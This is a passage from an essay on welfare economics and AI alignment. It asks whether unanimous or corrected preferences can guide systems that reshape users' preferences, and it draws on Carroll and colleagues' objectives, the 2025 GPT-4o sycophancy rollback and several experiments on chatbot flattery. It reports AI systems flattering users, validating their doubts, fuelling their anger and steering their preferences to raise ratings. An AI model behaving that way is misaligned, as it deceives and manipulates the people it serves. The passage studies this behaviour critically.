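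Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives one could give the system. The table applies them to the policy of showing Bob the theories in every round.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Score for always showing the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's in each round, as he then is | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Final | Bob's at the end | +300 |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | −300 |
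| Natural shifts | That of Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's in each round, but the system may not alter how his views would have developed | Not allowed |
| Myopic | Bob's now, looking one round ahead | −100 |
| Privileged | That of whichever Bob the designer picks | −300 or +300 |
| ParetoUD | That of every Bob the system could produce | −300 and +300, so rejected |

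The real-time and final objectives both reward the system for converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems come closest to the real-time objective, since a click reflects the person's state at that moment. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. By then, the answer may already have flattered them or hidden something from them.

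The initial objective leaves Bob alone only because he isn't a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences. If he already were, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. The objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would persuade him to become a poet and then keep him one, even though he was miserable. The natural shifts objective can have the same result, since Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the system.

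Shortening a system's horizon, or how far ahead it plans, prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others. A system that plans only one round ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, since that loses 100 at first. But it does gain by offering clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces the user's trust in the recommendations later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. With a longer horizon, however, a system has more time to benefit from having changed someone. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two possible states and no way back. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system with the real-time objective will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

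This comparison of averages has the same flaw that Broome found in Yaari's model of addiction. If we subtract 200 from every score that Bob gives as a conspiracy theorist, his preferences don't change, because he still prefers seeing the theories by the same margin. But each round of showing them now scores −100 even after his conversion, so a system maximizing the real-time objective would not convert him. In practice the company sets the scale by counting every click equally, whoever makes it, but this doesn't show that a click by the converted Bob reflects as much benefit as a click by the original Bob.

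### Acting only when every version approves

The last objective in the table avoids the problem of scale. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could come to have,

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing),

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of that state. ParetoUD tells the system to choose among these policies, and to pick one that cannot be improved on for some version of the person without being worse for another. It is a Pareto principle with one person's possible selves in place of the members of a group. (It also resembles the unambiguous choice relation in behavioural economics, which ranks options only where a person's choices never conflict.) Because each version compares the two options on its own scale, subtracting 200 from one version's scores makes no difference.

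Unlike a ban on influence, the rule allows the system to change people when all their possible selves would welcome it, but any one of those selves can veto the change. Suppose a pupil who dislikes mathematics scores a term of lessons at −10, while the person she would become after taking them scores it at +50. Under the rule, the tutoring system must then do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings, including Bob's, doing nothing may be the only policy that satisfies the rule. This is a serious drawback for educational software or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

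The veto extends to versions of a user that will never exist. If a system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that version of him can veto a course on how to check sources, even if the system never converts him. A more persuasive system can produce more versions of a person, so the rule permits it to do less. This may be appropriate caution about manipulation, but it also stops the most capable systems from giving help that almost every version of the person would want.

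The rule also needs a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a chatbot that someone has just asked for advice. It relies on preferences throughout, so if every possible version of the two smokers preferred cheap tobacco, a system that found it for them could satisfy the rule.

### An update that test users liked

In one well-documented case, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model its chatbot ChatGPT then used. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users by agreeing with them or flattering them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

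Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, it gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

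In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and others had already found that people sometimes rate answers that agree with them more highly, even when those answers are no more truthful. The GPT-4o episode showed the same thing in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is good evidence for the first two steps of the loop, in which users reward flattery and training supplies more of it, but not for the third, in which users come to want something different. The update lasted only a few days, and OpenAI did not report any such change.

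Ratings can also mislead in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality or lead her to judge or act against her own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

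Some users later regretted what they had done. A few who had sent personal messages written by the chatbot said things like "it wasn't me". These later judgements conflict with the ratings they gave at the time, and a company that trains on ratings collects only the ratings. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could not observe what people did after the conversation. They also allow that some people may really want to defer to an adviser.

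### Flattery in experiments

Experiments can compare how much people like an answer with what they do after reading it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

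Participants rated the endorsing chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it. But they were also about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28 and 21 per cent.

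Given these results, even a unanimous preference among users for the flattering chatbot would be weak evidence that it was better for them. A company that relies on its users' agreement also leaves out other people the chatbot affects, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology, and the Pareto principle would count their preferences too.

It is less clear how much harm the flattery did. Cheng and colleagues write in the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. Some participants may have had little to apologise for, and the disapproving chatbot may have made them too contrite. Without a neutral chatbot or a group that got no advice, the experiment cannot show whether the flattering or the disapproving chatbot influenced people more.

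In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks in one of four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth had no chatbot. People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points against 5.70, although they spent as much time with others.

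This is closer to the third step of the loop, because the chatbot's style affected whom people wanted to turn to. The effects were small, however, and the lower satisfaction has more than one possible explanation. Participants' friendships may have become worse. Or the friendships may have stayed the same while people started to expect the effortless understanding they got from the chatbot, in which case Elster's point about rising expectations would apply.

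A pleasant conversation may also have little lasting effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which people whose chatbot sought a relationship with them felt better during conversations, by about 2.5 percentage points, than people whose chatbot avoided a relationship. The improvement in mood shrank over repeated sessions, and the participants' psychological and social health did not improve.

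### Whether users want ever more flattery

Competition between companies would push flattery up without limit if people always preferred the more flattering of two chatbots, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

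Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found instead that people preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic version of it. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone, talked to the ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

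The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it made people's choices less extreme, bringing those who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer. This is probably because the other 38 per cent of considerations included things people had not thought of. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive people further apart. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect in either direction compared with deciding alone.

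These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Someone dividing up her savings may do better with a flattering adviser than with none, while someone who has quarrelled with her sister may do worse with a flattering adviser than with a frank one. Whether a flattering chatbot is an improvement under welfare-Pareto therefore depends on what it replaces, as was true of the village developer's campaign.

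Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found no sign that users prefer extra flattery. They gave the same language model different instructions and tested how often it stayed correct when a user repeatedly challenged it. The version told to put accuracy first did so 82 per cent of the time, the version with no special instructions 60 per cent, and the most sycophantic version 9 per cent. In two further experiments, about 400 people discussed policy or revised emails with one of the versions. These participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions either. With only about 50 people per version in each experiment, Naveed and Fain could have missed moderate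 differences, and users may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its accuracy.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already give about as much validation as users want. If so, the loop should stop near the present level, which may explain why they found no clear upward trend across 54 other models. But their participants made all their decisions in one experiment. If weeks of flattery make people want more of it, the stopping point will move, and this kind of experiment would not detect the change.

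### Users who would rather the platform closed

Companies also treat continued use as a sign of approval, and this can mislead them even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 students use a social media platform. Each would demand $50 to leave while the others stayed, because she would miss what her friends were doing, but would pay $20 to have the platform closed for everyone. The platform's total value to them is $5,000 if measured by what they would demand to leave individually, but −$2,000 if measured by what they would pay to close it.

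In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found this pattern for TikTok and Instagram, using experiments in which college students' answers had real financial consequences. On the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms benefited their users. When the researchers included the harm each platform does to people who stay off it, the result was negative for both. Many active users wanted the platform not to exist.

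Preference-Pareto works well in the invented example. Everyone prefers closure, so closure is better, and no one's preferences need to be questioned. A student's use of the platform shows only that she doesn't want to be the one person without it, so it would be a mistake to infer that she prefers a world with it. In the actual study, the agreement was incomplete. Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 working paper describes "large shares" of active users as preferring that the platforms not exist. Other users presumably want to keep them, so the Pareto principle would not rank closure above the present situation.

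This kind of trap differs from the loop, in which people's preferences change. But a recommender system that learns from viewing time would treat a trapped user, a user whose preferences have changed and a contented user the same way.

### The case against preferences as the target

*Alignment* is the project of making AI systems act in accordance with what people value. The usual aim is that a system should satisfy a person's preferences as far as possible or, for many people, some aggregate of their preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are not basic enough for this role, because people form them from values and reasons that a ranking of options leaves out. Expected utility theory does not help, since it requires only that preferences be consistent and provides no test of which ones are acceptable.

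Mongin similarly objected to unanimous preference, arguing that an observer needs to know people's reasons as well as their rankings. A chatbot can get the same thumbs-up from someone who learned something as from someone who enjoyed being praised. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to systems that shape preferences. If people partly construct their preferences while using a system, satisfying those preferences does not show whether the system respects users or has persuaded them to want what it offers.

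Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. A good assistant would not flatter people simply because they rate flattery highly, just as a good doctor doesn't prescribe whatever her patients ask for.

A defender of preferences can reply that the flattery experiments show only that ratings are poor evidence of what people prefer. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Someone may therefore prefer a truthful adviser but, at a given moment, also prefer the flattering answer. The developer could serve the first preference and ignore the second. This is a sensible policy, but the developer needs a reason to give the first preference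 priority, and it may not be the stronger of the two. If the reason is that truthful advice is better for people, or that an adviser's role requires it, then something other than preference justifies the policy.

Another reply is that the proposal still relies on preferences. If everyone with a stake must agree on the standards, the standards rest on a unanimous preference, and people who have used a chatbot for years may have learned from it what to expect of one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer this in part, because a public negotiation gives people more chance to hear objections than a rating button does. On the authority view, the agreement could also make the standards legitimate. But people with different values will often fail to agree, and the proposal then needs a way to choose standards without unanimity.

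### Who defines wellbeing

A developer could try to avoid the loop by training a system to improve people's wellbeing. Carroll and colleagues would call this a privileged objective, because the same standard applies whatever the person comes to prefer. If being a conspiracy theorist is bad for Bob, the system no longer scores higher by turning him into one.

Whether this works depends on how the developer measures wellbeing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. If the developer measures wellbeing by asking people how satisfied they are, the system can again score well by changing its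 users, this time by changing how satisfied they feel instead of what they prefer.

Alice's blood pressure would be harder to influence by soothing her. But if the developer uses it to measure her wellbeing, someone has decided that her health matters more than her enjoyment of food. Self-reports can require a similar decision. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations but were less satisfied with their social lives. A company that defined wellbeing by how users feel after a conversation would keep the flattery, while one that defined it by satisfaction with their social lives would remove it. Since flattery can bring users back, the company has a financial interest in the first definition.

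Even a company with good intentions might do harm. Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgements for a person's, "however well-intentioned", may disempower them. A wellbeing target could reward an AI for this substitution. If the developer's theory of wellbeing implied that Derek should be a poet, the AI would have a reason to make him one, whatever he came to think about it.

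Developers still have this power if they avoid a wellbeing target. OpenAI chooses which signals to reward and how much weight each gets, and it decided to withdraw an update that its test users had liked. In its account of the episode, OpenAI accepts responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings alone has also decided what counts as success, and has chosen a measure that its own product can influence.

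Evidence about wellbeing can also serve as a check on models instead of a training target. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block the release of models that behave badly, even when users seem to like them. Such a check requires only agreement that certain things are bad for people, such as advice that reinforces a delusion, rather than a complete theory of wellbeing. Platitudes of the kind Hausman relies on may be enough for that. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before its release, which would take part of the release decision away from the company that profits from the model. But a check before release does not change what the training rewards. If ratings remain part of the target, each new version may still learn forms of flattery that the tests fail to detect.

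## Counting only corrected preferences

Someone who distrusts users' ratings may also not want a company or a government to decide what is good for people. As a compromise, a defender of preference-Pareto can apply the principle to corrected preferences. The observer lists the defects that disqualify a preference and works out what each person would prefer without those defects. If everyone's corrected preferences rank x above y, x is better for the group.

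If the villagers had known about the arsenic in the new well, they would presumably all have preferred the old one, so the observer ranks the old well higher without having to say what makes a life go well. Most cases are harder, because people disagree about which defects to correct, and it is often unclear what someone would want without them.

### True preferences and laundered preferences

In 1977 Harsanyi distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her *true* preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind that favoured rational choice. Harsanyi wanted utilitarians to count only true preferences. He later wrote of actual and informed preferences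 in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*.

Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences is a different kind of correction from working out what someone would want if they thought more clearly. Lewd would still want Prude to read the book however much he knew, so an observer who ignores that wish is overruling him.

The political theorist Robert Goodin called both kinds of correction "laundering preferences" in his 1986 essay of that name. He contrasted filters on the input to a social decision, which remove some preferences before the rest are added up, with filters on the output, such as rights that block certain outcomes whatever people want. He also thought that people launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. For example, a husband who likes to eat first and best may find it hard to justify this to his neighbours.

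With self-laundering, the observer doesn't have to censor anyone's preferences. But the husband may only have learned to keep quiet about his, and his wife may keep quiet about hers too if she depends on his goodwill. So a preference that people are afraid to state in public may be a bad one, or the person who holds it may just have little power.

### From the informed self to the informed adviser

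In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person repeatedly brings all the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt expected this to weaken desires that come from false beliefs, unrepresentative experiences or early deprivation, such as a rich woman's compulsion to hoard money because she grew up poor.

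The procedure relies only on values the person already has, but vivid information can also destroy desires that have nothing wrong with them. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone vividly aware of what goes on inside other people's bodies might no longer want to dine with them. This would hardly show that dinner parties had been bad for the person.

James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) requires a closer connection between a desire and its object. It defines an informed desire as one that a person forms because she appreciates what the object is like. Disgust at digestion does not come from appreciating what a dinner party is like, so this definition can exclude it. However, someone has to judge what counts as proper appreciation, and it is harder to keep values out of that judgement than out of Brandt's procedure.

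A further problem is that an informed person may need different things from an uninformed one. A tourist who knew everything about Rome would not want a guidebook, but the actual tourist might still be better off with one. Peter Railton therefore proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. He imagined a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, imagining himself back in that position, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids.

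For a group, this means asking whether everyone's adviser would recommend x over y. Suppose everyone in a village prefers a brass band to a string quartet, but half of them would prefer the quartet if they knew music thoroughly. After the first kind of correction, the villagers no longer agree, although they would all enjoy the band more as they are. Their advisers could still all recommend the band.

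The adviser may nevertheless have little in common with the person she advises. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* cites Don Loeb's objection that a fully informed version of someone would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see why her motives should matter, even her motives on that person's behalf. It also cites Sarch's point that if "full information" includes the true theory of wellbeing, the account explains nothing. The adviser would then recommend whatever that theory implied, and we could consult the theory directly.

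Fumagalli gives up such *ideal* preferences and defends *informed* ones, which a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement about her options. Informed preferences may be incomplete and even partly inconsistent, and how much information she needs can depend on the choice. This makes the theory more realistic, but the observer then has to decide how much information is enough.

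### Choices that never reverse

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) compare what someone chooses in different circumstances and keep only the rankings on which all her choices agree. They therefore avoid imagining what a better-informed person would want.

Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect a person's choice but that the observer does not treat as relevant to how good the options are. Examples are the order of the options, which of them is the default, and when she chooses. To tell ancillary conditions from features of the options, they suggest asking what would stay the same if a planner chose for her. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which she picks it would not carry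 over to the planner's choice, so it belongs to d.

Let G be the set of situations that the observer accepts as a guide to a person's welfare. Then x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P\* y, if she never chooses y in a situation in G where x is also available. She need not always choose x, since she might choose a third option.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler that framed a choice in two ways. The researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Students in both groups went home with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers.

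Suppose every student in a class would show both of these valuations, depending on the question. A university can give every student a mug or give every student the same sum of money.

| Sum of money | Each student's choice if asked to choose | Each student's choice if asked to sell | Unambiguous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Mug | Mug | Mug |
| $5 | Money | Mug | None |
| $8 | Money | Money | Money |

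At $5, everyone prefers the money in one frame and the mug in the other. An observer who applied preference-Pareto to their answers would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on how he framed the question. If he counted only unambiguous choices, the principle would not rank the two options.

In cases like this one, people choose consistently within each frame. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if every frame can occur with every set of options, and a person maximises some utility function in each frame, x P\* y holds exactly when x has more utility than y in every frame. It is as if she had a separate self for each frame and all her selves had to agree. In a class of 30 students with two frames each, 60 selves must then agree, so the options are left unranked if even one student reverses her choice between frames.

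### Why the relation is consistent

The relation P\* can never contain a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it did, so that a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a. Bernheim and Rangel assume that G contains at least one situation in which exactly these three options are available, and that she chooses something in it. If she chooses a, this contradicts c P\* a, because c was available. Likewise, choosing b contradicts a P\* b, and choosing c contradicts b P\* c. The same reasoning works for a cycle of any finite length.

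This helps with the restless islanders, who always wanted to switch between fishing and tourism. If the observer treats their current work as an ancillary condition, they do not unambiguously choose either life. He therefore no longer has to recommend a series of expensive switches, but he cannot recommend that they stay where they are either.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P\* is the most informative relation that never overrules a choice in G. Any additional ranking of x above y would involve a pair where she sometimes chooses y when x is available. The observer would then have to say that she could have done better in a situation he accepts as a guide to her welfare.

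### Pareto optima for inconsistent people

To extend the method to a group, let Pᵢ\* be the relation for person i. An option x is a *weak generalised Pareto optimum* if no available option y satisfies y Pᵢ\* x for every person i. Such an optimum exists whenever some member of the group would choose something from the whole set of options, because her Pᵢ\* ranks nothing in that set above what she would choose.

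The more inconsistent people are, the more optima there tend to be. Suppose Ann values a mug at $3.12 or $7.12, depending on the frame, and Ben always values it at $6. If Ann always valued it at $3.12, only an arrangement in which Ben has the mug could be optimal, since if she had it, he could buy it for $5 and both would gain. If she always valued it at $7.12, only an arrangement in which she has it could be optimal. Because her value varies, either arrangement is optimal. If Ann has the mug, Ben would have to pay more than $7.12 for her to sell in both frames, which is more than it is worth to him. If Ben has it, Ann would have to pay him more than $6, which she would do in only one frame.

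Bernheim and Rangel use this definition to generalise the first theorem of welfare economics, which concerns competitive markets. Suppose consumers have bought what they chose at the going prices, but there is another arrangement that every consumer would unambiguously choose over what she got. No consumer could have afforded her share of it, or she would not have chosen as she did. The other arrangement would therefore be worth more in total at those prices, and firms that maximise profit would already have produced it if they could. So the market outcome is a weak generalised Pareto optimum, even if consumers choose inconsistently or foolishly.

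Most of this result follows from the definition, so it supports markets less than it seems to. If the observer accepts every choice as a guide to welfare, he cannot criticise a market for giving people what they chose. The theorem can fail if he rejects some of their choices, and Bernheim and Rangel think he sometimes should.

### Deleting suspect choices

Their main reason for deleting a situation from G is that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know traffic comes from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that they prefer the risk, but the observer can look at what they do when they notice the traffic.

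Evidence for such errors can come from outside the choice. In another of their examples, a man chooses x when he hears both options described and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been dark, the observer has good reason to rely on the choice of x. A test of what someone knew, or a brain scan showing damage to the visual system, could also provide such evidence.

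In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use makes the brain overestimate the drug's reward when it encounters cues associated with the drug. Suppose the two smokers would both choose the tobacco tax a month in advance, but choose cheap tobacco whenever they can see a cigarette. If the observer counts all their choices, the principle ranks neither policy above the other. If the observer deletes the choices they make in sight of a cigarette, both smokers unambiguously choose the tax, and the principle ranks it higher.

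Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking the smokers which of their choices should count only adds one more choice to the collection. A smoker who says in advance that her advance choices should count is making another advance choice, and the observer would need a reason to give it more authority than the choices she makes with a cigarette in front of her.

Bernheim later made the test for a mistake more precise. As Fumagalli describes it, a choice is a mistake if the person characterises her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen something else without this error. If nobody could have known about the arsenic, the villagers made no mistake on this test, and their choice of the new well stands. Harsanyi would correct their choice, because he asks what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

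The method also cannot detect a preference that is bad for people but never varies. If the two smokers understand what tobacco does and also choose it a month in advance, cheap tobacco is their unambiguous choice. The same goes for a wife who always lets her husband eat first.

Bernheim and Rangel mention that the observer might also delete situations in which someone manipulates the person. The households would then unambiguously choose to keep their village green, because only the choices they made before the developer's actors arrived would count. This is probably the right result, but the observer must first be able to tell manipulation from persuasion.

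### Whether a rational agent lies beneath the errors

Economists usually call this approach *preference purification*, a term from Hausman. Infante and colleagues argue that it assumes a strange picture of human beings, in which a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell that causes errors. The economist's task is to work out what the agent inside wanted. But psychologists have found no such agent, and economists who write this way do not explain how it would think.

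Their objection is strongest when there is nothing for the person to be wrong about. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy if asked in the late afternoon, when most people were hungrier, even with the same delivery time. The time of asking seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week. But this does not show whether a worker truly prefers the apple or the Mars bar, or whether he has a true preference at all.

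Economists who recommend "nudges", small changes in how options are presented, face the same difficulty. Sunstein and Thaler discuss a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. They want its director to make the customers better off by the customers' own judgement, but they also say that these customers have no well-formed preferences to discover.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, many people fail to pick the cheapest. Everyone can agree that this is an error because the tariffs have an objective ranking by price, whereas there is no objective ranking of mugs and snacks.

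Fumagalli answers that informed preferences do not require an inner agent. They must meet conditions of information and consistency, which an observer can check without assuming anything about the mental process that produced the preferences. For example, Bernheim and Rangel's method defines mistakes by people's information, not by how far their choices depart from some hidden ranking. Lukas Beck's *The econ within or the econ above* (2023) similarly argues that purification needs only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons.

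This is a good reply to the claim that purification rests on false psychology. It helps less with the case of the workers choosing snacks. An observer can say that wanting an apple for next Tuesday conflicts with wanting a Mars bar instead, but removing either preference would resolve the conflict. The debate has also narrowed because Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

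### Different corrections, different preferences

A version of the Allais paradox shows why consistency alone cannot determine the correction. People compare two pairs of gambles:

| Gamble | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. In expected utility theory, preferring 1 to 2 means that 0.11 × U($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × U($2,500,000), and preferring 4 to 3 means the reverse, so one of the two preferences must change. The theory does not determine which. If everyone in a group has this pattern, one correction preserves their unanimous preference for gamble 1 over gamble 2 and the other reverses it.

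An observer who wants one stable ranking for each person must therefore sometimes override a choice that the person makes with full understanding. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result about this conflict between consumer sovereignty and the requirement that the preferences used to judge welfare should not vary with context. It argues that each approach in the field uses one of these two principles to infer welfare from behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel defer to choices and accept that many options will remain unranked.

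Fumagalli thinks critics exaggerate how much remains unclear. When people's choices are intransitive, economists can often recover a ranking from the large part that is transitive, and experiments show that many people willingly revise intransitive choices once they notice them. Eye-tracking data can also help show whether someone looked at all the options, and factual questions can test whether she understood them. If her valuation of something varies with the frame, the observer can at least put a lower and an upper bound on it.

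Bounds are enough for many purposes. An official who knows that a park is worth between $3 million and $7 million to a town can approve it if it costs $2 million. But applying the Pareto principle requires ranking the options for each person separately, which is impossible if even one person's bounds include the price. The corrections that Fumagalli defends are therefore better suited to measuring individual welfare, which is his main concern, than to establishing unanimity in a large group.

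He also argues that satisfying well-informed, consistent preferences tends to serve people better than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. Someone with intransitive preferences, for instance, may pay to end up back where she started, as the restless islanders did. This is a reason to remove the intransitivity, but it does not show which of her preferences to remove.

### Whether corrected preferences track wellbeing

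Even perfectly corrected preferences might not show what is good for the people who have them. Someone who prefers to suffer a harm in another person's place may fully understand her choice.

Fumagalli replies that such contested cases are the exception. People's informed preferences are often about their own lives, and rival theories of wellbeing have contested cases too. He adds that someone who thinks wellbeing consists in satisfying informed preferences can still agree that friendship or health constitutes wellbeing, if it does so because people want it when well informed. Like Sarch, he doubts that economists can treat preferences merely as evidence of wellbeing without relying on some theory of what wellbeing is.

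These points help defend the theory against outright dismissal, but contested cases matter more for a principle without exceptions. The residents of the town that would gladly pay a tax for famine relief abroad could remain unanimous however well informed they were. To judge the town's own wellbeing, an observer would have to exclude their preference because it concerns other people, even if it was fully informed.

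Fumagalli discusses two further objections. The first is that economists use "preference" for different things, including choices, dispositions and judgements. He answers that different purposes call for different concepts, and that his conditions rule some of them out. But an observer looking for unanimity must at least use the same concept for everyone, since Ann's choice of x and Ben's judgement that x is better are not an agreement. The second objection is that economists should replace preferences with something more basic, such as desires or brain activity. He replies that people's basic desires can also be vague, that theorists disagree about which ones matter, and that similar brain processes can lead to choices with very different effects on welfare.

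### Agreements that correction creates or dissolves

Deleting choices in Bernheim and Rangel's framework can create agreement but cannot destroy it. If someone never chooses y when x is available in a large set of situations, the same is true in any subset, so each deletion preserves every existing ranking and may add new ones. In the example of the mug and $5, deleting the situations in which students sell makes the money everyone's unambiguous choice, while deleting those in which they choose between the two makes it the mug. An observer could therefore produce unanimity for either option without any evidence that either group misunderstood the question.

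Supplying information can also end an agreement. In Mongin's story, everyone in L wants the bridge, but if they all knew that businesses from across the river would move in, those who love the old way of life would oppose the bridge. This seems to be an advantage of correction, though the filters on conflicting beliefs are meant to handle such cases without requiring the observer to know whether the businesses will come.

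The hardest case for the approach is one where everyone's corrected preferences favour an option that nobody now prefers. For example, all the villagers might want the new well while their corrected preferences all favour the old one. On the constitutive view, if wellbeing consists in satisfying corrected preferences, the old well is better for them whatever they now think. On the evidential view, the corrected preferences are probably better evidence than the actual ones. But on the authority view, corrected preferences carry no weight, because they aren't decisions anyone has made. An official who closed the new well could claim to be protecting the villagers, but not to be doing what they had chosen.

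He could avoid this problem by telling them about the arsenic. If he has predicted their corrected preference accurately, it will become their actual preference, and they can close the well themselves. This is harder with the smokers, who may know all about tobacco and still want it cheap whenever they see a cigarette. It is impossible with the students, because nobody can tell them a fact that would show whether the mug is worth $3.12 or $7.12.

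## Putting wellbeing in the place of preference

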